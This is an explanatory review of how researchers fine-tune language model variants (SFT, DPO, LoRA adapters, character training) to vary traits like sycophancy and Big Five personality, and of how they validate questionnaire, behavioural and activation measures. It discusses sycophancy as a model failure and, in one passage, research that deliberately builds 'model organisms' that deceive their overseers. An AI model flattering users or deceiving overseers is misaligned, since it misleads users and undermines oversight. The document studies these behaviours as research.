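# Fine-tuned model variants as trait manipulations in language model psychology

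## What does it mean to use a fine-tuned model as a trait manipulation?

Language model psychology studies how language models tend to behave, using tools first built for studying people. Researchers give models questionnaires and score their behaviour in test conversations. They can also read a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Much of this work concerns traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists sycophancy and hallucination as the two most extensively documented behavioural failures of instruction-tuned models. A basic question for the field is whether the different tools give consistent results for a trait. To answer it, researchers need models that differ in the trait. One way to get them is to fine-tune copies of one model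 to have more or less of it.

Suppose a research group takes an ordinary chat model and trains one copy of it to flatter. The group has both models answer questionnaire items such as "I praise work that I think is poor" on a scale from 1 to 5. It holds two hundred conversations with each model, in which a user defends a wrong answer or shows off a weak poem, and a judge (usually another language model) marks the sycophantic replies. The group also measures how far each model's activations point in a direction associated with sycophancy. *Identifying Persona Vectors Allows AI Model Builders to Edit Out Sycophancy* describes how to find such a direction. Researchers average the activations over responses that show the trait and over responses that do not, then subtract one average from the other.

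In a hypothetical example, training raises the share of replies in which the model gives in from 12 to 71 percent and triples the activation reading, but the average questionnaire answer stays at 2. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of sycophancy in models. But the training may also have instilled a habit of flattering in chat that does not affect how the model describes itself, in which case the unchanged answer would not indicate a flaw in the questionnaire.

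A trait is a model's lasting tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. A method is a way of measuring a trait, whether by self-report, observed behaviour or a reading of activations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that no one can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Sycophancy is a construct, and the 71 percent is a score from one method that may or may not be a good measure of it.

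### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) address this problem for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They call every test a "trait-method unit" because its scores vary partly because people differ in the trait and partly because they react differently to the form of the test. A single test cannot separate the two, so Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations between the measures.

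Here is an invented matrix for sycophancy and talkativeness, with correlations computed across thirty models:

| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Talkativeness, questionnaire | Sycophancy, conversations | Talkativeness, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy, questionnaire** | (.88) | | | |
| **Talkativeness, questionnaire** | .35 | (.85) | | |
| **Sycophancy, conversations** | .60 | .12 | (.90) | |
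| **Talkativeness, conversations** | .10 | .55 | .30 | (.92) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how closely a measurement agrees with a repetition of itself. They should be high, but they don't show what the measurement captures. The most important cells are .60 and .55, where two different methods measure the same trait. The measures have convergent validity when these values are clearly above zero and reasonably large.

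Discriminant validity depends on the remaining cells. The .12 and .10 are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. These pairs share neither trait nor method, so their correlations must be lower than .60 and .55. The .35 and .30 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They should also be lower than .60 and .55, but Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed this condition. The gap between .35 and values around .11 estimates how much the questionnaire format alone contributes. Campbell and Fiske also require the traits to show the same pattern of correlations regardless of method, but a matrix with only two traits has no pattern to compare.

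If the .60 fell to .15 and the .35 rose to .75, the questionnaire would mostly measure something general, perhaps a readiness to tick "agree". Campbell and Fiske found roughly this pattern in a 1934 study of schoolchildren that compared peer ratings with a word-association test. Within the peer ratings, courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at .63 to .78. Across the two methods, each trait correlated with itself at .10 to .16, and these were the four best traits of eight. Language models have a similar problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites work in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and other work in which the factors behind personality questionnaires followed the direction in which items are scored more than their content.

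*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the matrix's criteria from people to AI models, examining 56 benchmarks to see whether those meant to test the same concept rank models alike. The difference between methods still matters because Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with agreement between similar methods near the reliability end. Agreement between two questionnaires about a model's sycophancy is therefore weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a questionnaire and scored conversations.

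None of this works without trait variance, meaning differences in the trait between the models of a study. With two models, as in the flattery example, any two scores that differ at all correlate at exactly +1 or −1, which is useless. Even thirty models are little help if they are nearly alike. Take two methods that each record the trait plus an independent error of the same size. Their correlation is

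r = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

where σ_T is the spread of the trait across models and σ_E the spread of the error. If the trait varies twice as much as the error, r is .80. If it varies half as much, r is .20, with the same two instruments. So a low correlation among similar models does not convict either method, and a high one among variants that researchers trained to extremes will overstate the agreement to expect among ordinary models.

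Campbell and Fiske warn that restricting the range of one trait more than another is more dangerous than restricting both equally. A set of model variants trained only for more or less sycophancy has this problem, because the training widens the range of sycophancy but leaves the range of talkativeness unchanged. This biases comparisons between cells of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A fair test of discriminant validity needs variants that differ in at least two traits.

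### How researchers train a variant

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The starting point is the origin model, usually one that a developer has already tuned to follow instructions. (Many papers call it the "base model", which invites confusion, since the same phrase often means a pretrained model without any instruction tuning.)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest technique. Researchers collect example responses and adjust the model's weights so that it assigns those responses a higher probability, token by token. To train a model to flatter, they might use several thousand conversations, written by themselves or by another model, in which the assistant praises whatever it is shown.

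Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give each response y to a prompt x an implicit score, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The ratio compares the response's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under a frozen reference copy, π_ref. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the effect is stronger for pairs in which the rejected response still scores higher. To train a model to be sycophantic, a researcher could pair a preferred response that praises a weak poem with a rejected one that criticises it fairly. Training has less effect on features the two responses share, such as topic or language.

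Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on texts that describe a behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A generated news article might report that a certain assistant always sides with its users, and the model learns to predict that article like any other text. Developers use a related idea to shape a model's character. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic confirmed that it had used supervised training to make Claude models adhere to a long document about who Claude should be.

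The choice of fine-tuning technique can affect measurements of the trait. Documents that describe an assistant as a flatterer give a model material for answering a questionnaire, while demonstrations of flattery train it to flatter. The training data could therefore cause a model's self-reports to disagree with its behaviour.

Any of these techniques can change all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. The common form of addition is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, proposed because retraining every parameter of a very large model, and storing a full copy for each task, costs too much. For a single weight matrix of the network, with an adjustable scale, the formula is

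W = W₀ + s·BA

W₀ is the origin model's matrix, which stays frozen. B and A are two thin matrices that the training fills in. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA then has the same shape as W₀, so one can add it on or take it off again. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 64 holds about 524,000, roughly 3 percent as many. The factor s is the adapter scale. (Training normally includes a constant of its own, which *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) writes out as α/r. In the formula above that constant is already part of BA, and s multiplies the finished product.)

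At s = 0 the model is the origin model, and at s = 1 it is the variant as trained. Values in between apply part of the change, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values reverse it. One training run therefore yields a series of models, like different doses of a drug. The weights move in a straight line as s grows, but the network is nonlinear, so its behaviour could in principle change erratically or reverse direction.

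*Persona Cartography* (2026) tested adapters for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each adapter's target trait changed largely monotonically with the adapter's scale, s, and the models kept their performance on capability benchmarks at moderate scales. Performance suffers at larger scales, which limits the usable range. The value of s does not measure the amount of a trait, so two adapters at s = 1 can differ greatly in strength. Researchers who want to match their strengths have to measure each adapter's effect.

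### Other ways to make models differ

Researchers can also get trait variance without training anything. The easiest way is a system prompt that tells the model to play a flatterer, but a model that follows the prompt will also follow it when answering a questionnaire, so agreement between methods may show only that it followed the prompt. The effect can also fade. In *Persona Cartography*, a system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score drifted back to baseline over a fifteen-turn conversation, while an adapter kept it down. Steering, which adds a trait direction to the activations as the model runs, can be about as strong as training. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a mean of 9.60 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for supervised fine-tuning. *The Steerable Self* found a consistent dose-response in both directions for activation addition in small Llama models, though not for other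 steering techniques. Steering can make output less coherent, a problem that *Steering at the Source* (2026) traces to interventions on the residual stream, the main channel between a network's layers. An experimenter who pushes activations along a direction can also hardly count a reading along that direction as separate evidence. Comparing released models needs no intervention, but there are few of them, they differ in size, data and developer, and they share biases in how they answer questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is a large study of its kind, yet with 25 models a correlation of .50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about .13 to .75. Fine-tuning avoids much of this, but it takes more work and brings collateral change, meaning whatever the training alters besides the target trait.

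### Testing an instrument, or standing in for other models

Researchers use trained variants for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is to test whether a measurement responds to a known change. The other is to learn about models that have the trait naturally, by studying the variant in their place. Lin argues that stronger claims need stronger evidence, and by that standard the first use is much easier to justify.

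To test a sycophancy questionnaire, a group needs model variants that are more sycophantic, and it has to confirm that they are without using the questionnaire. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. Human readers could provide one by judging replies without knowing which model wrote them. The group also needs a control adapter, made by the same pipeline without the target trait, because scores that change after any fine-tuning show only that the model was fine-tuned. The variants can serve this purpose even if no developer would ever produce such a model, because the questionnaire should detect sycophancy however it was produced.

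Results are harder to interpret when two methods fail to converge than when they succeed. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for a failure: neither method is adequate, one of them does not really measure the trait, or the trait is not a single thing and the responses are specific to each test. The last possibility is especially important for a trained variant, since it may have learned a set of flattering phrases rather than a general tendency to flatter. Testing for flattery in situations far from the training examples helps distinguish the two.

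A variant must meet much stricter requirements to stand in for other models. Its sycophancy should appear in the same situations as naturally occurring sycophancy, come with similar other traits, and, if the study draws conclusions about internals, arise from similar processes inside the network. A successful manipulation check does not establish any of this. Two models can give in to users equally often, one because it has learned to praise and the other because it yields to pressure, and a detector built on the first could miss the second.

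Alignment researchers often call such variants model organisms. They borrowed the term from biology, where it means a species, such as the laboratory mouse, that is studied closely in the hope that the results hold for other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 post by Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and Perez, argues that researchers should deliberately build models that show feared failures, such as deceiving their overseers, and study them in the laboratory. A model trained to flatter is closer to what biologists would call a disease model, such as a mouse strain bred to develop tumours. Tumours in such mice can differ from human ones in ways that matter for treatment. The name "model organism" therefore suggests that a variant stands in for other models, even where a study has only used it to test an instrument. One generally favourable comment under the post expresses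 some scepticism that model organisms give particularly strong evidence of how things will go "in the wild", at least early in such work.

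## Why not simply compare the models that already exist?

Developers have released hundreds of language models, and anyone can give several dozen of them the same questionnaire and test conversations. This costs far less than training variants. Several groups did this, or something close to it, in 2025 and 2026, and mostly found that a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour. But these results are hard to interpret, because released models differ in many ways unrelated to the trait being studied and may differ little in the trait itself.

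### Response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 29 psychological instruments to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary. Five of the instruments are the Big Five scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measure risk preference through questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They wanted to know how much of the variation between models came from response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale or pick the option with a certain label, regardless of the item's content.

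Reverse-keyed items make this bias visible. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. A neurotic respondent agrees with one and disagrees with the other, but a respondent with a preference for high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of model i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

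where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i the model's trait, b_i its response bias and ε_ij noise. The sign k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise averages out, so the mean answer is θ_i + b_i on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ_i + b_i on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these two means, added to m, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus m, estimates the bias.

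Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, close to the middle, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would call this model highly neurotic.

The same reasoning applies across a group of models, where the covariance of the two means is σ_b² − σ_θ², the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If ρ is the correlation between the two means, the bias accounts for a share of (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 in people and +.68 in models, so the bias's share was 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models.

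Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out changed the result only slightly. Among the open models, larger ones were barely less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models did better but did not consistently reach human levels. Some models tended to give high numbers and others low ones, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that general training towards agreeableness explains the bias.

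Response bias can also make an unreliable instrument look reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how strongly a scale's items correlate with one another, ranged from .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items but fell to around zero or below on balanced instruments. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the internal consistency of the models' answers, compared with −.41 for people's. Response bias also affected the behavioural tasks, because some models preferred option A whether or not it was the risky one.

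These biases are a serious problem for any study of convergent validity. Two questionnaires with only forward-keyed items could agree closely about a set of models because both record the same preference for high numbers. Agreement between a questionnaire and a behavioural task could also be low because each method would add a different error to its measurement of the trait, since the biases were more stable within one type of instrument than between types.

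### Self-report against rated behaviour

Results may also be poor because the Big Five are the wrong traits to ask a chatbot about. Items such as "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body and a social life. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this explanation with 300 new items about things that assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five scales. The models then wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. A panel of three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

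| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with a mean correlation of .51, but the mean correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was only .09. This weak correlation is hardest to explain away for guardedness, because its human ratings were the most reliable of the five traits, so a valid questionnaire could have correlated with them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

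Verbosity is a partial exception, but the evidence for it is weak. Its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). The scale also kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias could have affected the scores. Different kinds of self-report also ranked the same models differently. The ranking based on their choices between courses of action in short scenarios was unrelated to the ranking based on direct statements about the same tendencies.

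Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar gap in the advice models give. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option to a user.

These are fairly strong results against taking self-reports at face value, but 25 models are too few to determine the size of the correlation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. It also warns that its models are not independent, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each contributed several, and models from one family share training data and methods. Leaving out any single developer changed none of the conclusions about validity, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor had a similarity of only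 .61 to the original, where .95 counts as equivalent.

### Varying the settings of one model

Some researchers run a single model many times under slightly different conditions, rather than comparing models, and check whether its self-reports and behaviour change together. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 instruction-tuned models, varying the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the output is). The models filled in personality questionnaires and then took tests adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma, received it again with a user's contrary opinion, and could change its answer.

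About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50 percent. When the researchers told the models to play an agreeable character, questionnaire scores clearly reflected the instruction, but sycophantic behaviour hardly did. A system prompt can therefore make methods disagree, as well as make them falsely agree.

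However, a null result under small changes in settings is weak evidence about the questionnaire. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9 probably has little effect on how sycophantic a model is, so there may have been almost no trait variance to measure.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) raised two other objections to the earlier design in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Broad personality traits predict specific acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. The earlier design also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is a hard test of whether the two agree. The new study used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about attitudes or intentions towards one specific act in one specific setting. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47. Eleven models answered these questions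 and did four tasks, once within a single conversation and once in separate ones.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one session and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In a single conversation, across three of the four tasks combined, the more specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people. The Big Five still did not predict behavior. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign.

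Separating the sessions eliminated the agreement for sycophancy. The self-reports were reasonably stable between sessions (.59), so the change came from the behaviour. Each questionnaire asked the model about one of two opposite policies, and when those questions were still in its context, the model tended to adopt the policy it had just read about. The .47 therefore mostly reflects priming. Most of the correlation for honesty remained, while the correlation for implicit bias was still negative, so a model gave more stereotyped answers under the settings in which it stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour in separate sessions.

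A study that gives a trained variant a sycophancy questionnaire and then tests it in the same conversation will probably also overstate how well the two methods agree.

Internal readings don't validate self-report in comparisons between existing models. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own states during conversations, and the rating correlated most strongly with the activation reading for the same state in only 9 of 32 cases. All these correlations also describe fluctuations within one model. They don't show whether a model that is more sycophantic than others also describes itself as more sycophantic, which a comparison between models has to establish.

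### Evidence that released models do differ

One could conclude from all this that models have no stable differences worth measuring. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, give good evidence against that. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it suggests a gender. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They then split each rating into parts:

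y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Here y_ijk is the k-th rating of word i by model j, and μ is the overall mean. The term τ_i is the part of a word's rating that the models share, although Kriegmair and Wulff label it "Trait". β_j is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, and ε_ijk is noise. The term ι_ij is how far model j's ratings of word i consistently differ from what μ, τ_i and β_j predict. It accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for gender association.

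These peculiarities are also consistent across scales. A model's deviations on 13 of the scales predicted its deviations on the remaining one 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did. So the differences between models are real, but they are not quite differences in traits. A model's tendency to respond in one way across many situations would show up mainly in β_j, where the design can't separate it from response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the peculiarities predict any other behaviour.

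*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring a trait. It builds two questionnaire scales from patterns in models' answers. Scale A measures how readily a model attributes distress, loss of control or personal flaws to itself, and scale B measures how far it describes itself as warm, absorbed and in search of meaning. Forty-one models answered three versions of each scale, with no item text shared between versions. Versions of the same scale correlated at .84 on average, and versions of different scales at .27. Scores were also stable over eight months (r = .93).

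This follows the logic of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, but all three versions are questionnaires, so the .84 is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. Response bias is also present. In a later sample, the correlation between A and B fell from .36 to .03 once the researchers controlled for a tendency to agree.

That later sample had 206 open-weight models, 183 of which gave enough usable answers. It included 67 pairs of the same model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scale A hardly changed on average (+.04), although it moved by as much as .4 in either direction in individual pairs.

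Before-and-after pairs are much better evidence about causes than a comparison of unrelated models. Both members of a pair have the same architecture, size and pretraining data, so none of these can explain the difference between them. But pretrained models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to output a number on the scale, while the assistants answered in chat. Some of the rise in B could come from this difference in format. A higher B score also doesn't establish that a model is warmer in conversation, and Plisiecki and colleagues limit their claims to how models present themselves.

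### The case for making models differ

Existing models provide fewer independent cases than their number suggests, because models from the same family tend to score somewhat alike. In the sample of 206, a model's lineage explained 16 to 22 percent of the variance in its scores. Models in a family are therefore far from identical, but a researcher who adds a fourth size of a familiar model still gains less than a full new case. In the extreme case where models in a family were practically identical, a study of 25 models from five families of five would have only five independent cases, and a correlation of .50 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.68 to .96. Researchers also can't have developers make more families on request.

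Existing models also seem to differ little in some traits. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave models 2,262 everyday dilemmas and instructed them to recommend a single action. In each dilemma, one action expresses a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other goes against it. Even where human annotators split about evenly, on average at least 83 percent of the answers from ten models of different families favoured the same action. If each model had chosen at random, the average would be about 62 percent. Models that agree this often can't be far apart in the trait behind the recommendation, at least when they are forced to choose.

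A narrow range also changes how to read the result of Meyer and colleagues. The 84 percent for neuroticism is the bias's share of the variance, so even a moderate bias could produce a high figure if the models barely differed in neuroticism. If training made the spread of the trait four times as wide without changing the bias, the trait variance would be sixteen times as large, and the bias's share would drop to about 25 percent with the same questionnaire. Training may also change the bias, however, so a study of variants needs reverse-keyed items just as much.

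Released models also differ in ways that researchers don't control, such as size. Among the post-trained models in the sample of 206, larger ones scored lower on scale A (r = −.42), while among pretrained models size made almost no difference. Larger models were also much better at matching the human choice in dilemmas on which people largely agreed, where small models often did no better than chance. A questionnaire and a behavioural test could therefore correlate across released models because both depend on size. Researchers can adjust for size, but developer, training data, release date and reasoning training raise the same problem, and 25 models are too few for many adjustments. For most models, the training data also aren't public.

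Before-and-after pairs remove several of these differences, but ordinary post-training changes a model's knowledge, style, refusals and self-description all at once. Variants trained from one instruction-tuned model allow a narrower comparison because they share everything up to the last training step. The researcher chooses which trait that step targets and how strong the change is, and designs the control adapters. But the variants also share their origin model's peculiarities, so fifty of them are even less independent than fifty released models. Researchers can use them to test whether two methods agree about changes to that model, but would have to repeat the work on origin models from several families to claim that the methods agree for language models in general.

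## How are families of adapters trained to carry personality traits?

Companies that build chatbots deliberately shape their models' personalities, which they call character training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026), this involves no new algorithms. A company might filter stock phrases out of its training data or generate synthetic responses in the style it wants. Companies publish few details, so researchers who need variants with known traits mostly use open versions of the method.

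Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first of these families in *Open Character Training*. They trained one adapter for each combination of three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and misaligned ones.

### From a constitution to an adapter

In this method, training starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements that describe a character for the model to play. The humorous persona's list, for example, includes a willingness to tease users gently. The constitution Anthropic published in 2023 instead gave instructions for choosing between two responses.

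The next stage produces preference pairs for DPO. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of user requests in character. The student, which is the model being trained, answers the same requests without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. Some requests come from a general dataset. The researchers wrote others to bring out the persona, and these made training much more efficient.

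The student, now partly in character, then generated its own training material. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten prompts, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and collected 1,000 responses to each. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the student on these 12,000 texts and merged the adapters from the two training stages into one. A nonchalant version of Llama wrote in its biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles that restated its constitution.

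Maiya and colleagues tested the results by observing which traits the models chose to express rather than by giving them questionnaires, because earlier work had found that self-reports matched people's perceptions of a model poorly. They gave each model two trait words from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had it answer an ordinary request. A judge then guessed the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, as in chess ratings. The three models' trait rankings correlated at .44 on average before training and at .87 after training on a "loving" constitution. The method can therefore give models from different families a similar character, although some of the convergence may come from their shared teacher.

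The personas also persisted when the researchers told the variants to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. After this instruction, a classifier recognised the persona more often in trained variants than in models that had only a system prompt or steering. In another test, the origin model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the variant wrote the second. The stage of self-generated texts raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) in this test from .79 to .95 for Llama and from .66 to .86 for Qwen. A persona that persists under these conditions is closer to a lasting tendency than one that depends on a prompt.

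However, GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge in the trait-word test, so a variant could score well by matching the teacher's version of a trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may be circular. Their personas are also awkward to use in psychometrics. "Poetic", for example, has no obvious opposite, and a classifier could recognise it from vocabulary alone.

The choice of training text probably matters a great deal. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned two models on about 582,000 texts, mostly forum posts labelled with the writer's Myers-Briggs type, then told the models to play particular types in short scenes. (The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, or MBTI, is a popular test that sorts people into sixteen types, though psychologists often criticise its reliability and validity.) The fine-tuned models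 played the types no better than the origin models did. This is weak evidence because the judges agreed poorly with one another. The result is still plausible, because an extravert's forum post is mostly about its topic, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole post, not just the signs of extraversion.

### Ten Big Five adapters and a control

*Persona Cartography* applied a modified version of this method to the Big Five. For each trait, the researchers trained an amplifier, meant to raise it, and a suppressor, meant to lower it. The constitutions for these ten adapters describe the assistant as high or low in the target trait and as not varying in the other four. An eleventh adapter, the control, has a constitution under which the model should not vary in any of the five.

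The main change is to the preference pairs. In the original method, the preferred and rejected responses come from different models, GLM and Llama, so they differ in the trait and also in other ways, such as length, formatting and frequently used phrases. DPO trains on all of these differences. If t is the part of the difference due to the trait and h is the part due to authorship, an amplifier learns roughly t + h and its suppressor learns roughly −t + h. The two are therefore not opposites, and any effect of h on a measurement appears in all ten adapters.

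*Persona Cartography* therefore had the teacher write both responses, so that h largely cancels out. When the researchers tested both versions, this one weakened the correlations between traits and made amplifiers and suppressors shift the trait in opposite directions more reliably. Along the four directions in which the adapters' weights varied most, each amplifier also lay on the opposite side of the origin model from its suppressor, but only when the teacher had written both responses. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher produced adapters that behaved almost identically.

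The researchers measured each trait in two ways. They gave the model TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire on the Big Five, and scored it from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. They also used a language model to judge free text on a scale from −4 to 4, calibrated against a panel validated with human ratings. Unmodified Llama scored about 2 for openness on this scale, so an amplifier could add at most about 2 points, while a suppressor could remove up to about 6. Their raw effects are therefore not directly comparable.

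On Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait in both the questionnaire and the judged text, and shifted it more than any other trait, though the adapters were not fully independent. The researchers repeated the training on five other models but mostly tested those only with the questionnaire and a general knowledge test, so the evidence about behaviour comes largely from Llama 3.1 8B.

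An unreviewed project wiki, *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), gives more detailed figures for a partial replication on Qwen3.5-4B, which used constitutions from *Persona Cartography* but only the preference stage of the training. The table shows the change in judged scores as a percentage of the distance from the origin model's score to the end of the scale. The wiki's scores for emotional stability and intellect appear here as neuroticism (with the sign reversed) and openness.

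| Adapter | Shift in its own trait | Largest shift in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion amplifier | +64 | +39 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion suppressor | −21 | −27 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness amplifier | +60 | −27 (openness) |
| Agreeableness suppressor | −36 | −11 (extraversion) |
| Conscientiousness amplifier | +35 | −8 (neuroticism, openness) |
| Conscientiousness suppressor | −48 | +33 (neuroticism) |
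| Neuroticism amplifier | +26 | −22 (conscientiousness) |
| Neuroticism suppressor | −10 | −15 (openness) |
| Openness amplifier | +68 | −35 (conscientiousness) |
| Openness suppressor | −23 | −16 (agreeableness) |

Eight of the ten adapters changed their target trait more than any other. Each figure comes from only 24 responses, so the smaller differences may be noise, but side effects of 30 percent or more are hard to attribute to noise. The extraversion amplifier also makes the model clearly more agreeable.

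### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

Researchers can also add several adapters to one model, each with its own scale, which may again be negative:

W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

An earlier project, *Personality Vector* (2025), used the same idea. It subtracted a model's weights before personality training from its weights afterwards, scaled the difference, and merged it into other models.

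In *Persona Cartography*, inversion worked well for neuroticism. Gemma 3 27B tends to become frustrated and desperate when it repeatedly fails to solve an impossible puzzle. The neuroticism suppressor reduced this, and inverting the amplifier by applying it at a negative scale had a similar effect. Adding adapters together also worked, but only approximately. When the researchers combined a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier, conscientiousness and extraversion each ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

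If the effects of adapters add up, a researcher can use one adapter to cancel another's side effect. In the wiki's data, the extraversion amplifier raises extraversion by about 1.84 points on a seven-point scale and agreeableness by 0.90. The agreeableness suppressor lowers agreeableness by 1.32 and extraversion by 0.34. Adding the suppressor at a scale of 0.68 should bring agreeableness back to its starting point and leave extraversion 1.6 points higher. This calculation also assumes that the suppressor has 68 percent of its full effect at that scale. However, *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), an unreviewed text from the same project as the wiki, reports that the behavioural effects of its mixtures did not add up, so researchers should measure each mixture they intend to use.

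Mixtures of adapters also lose ability at large scales. *Persona Cartography* combined five adapters, one for each trait, at random scales on Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model's general knowledge. Performance mostly held up until the five scales added up to about 2, an average of 0.4 per adapter. Beyond that, losses became much more likely, though they depended on the adapters involved and were smaller in larger models.

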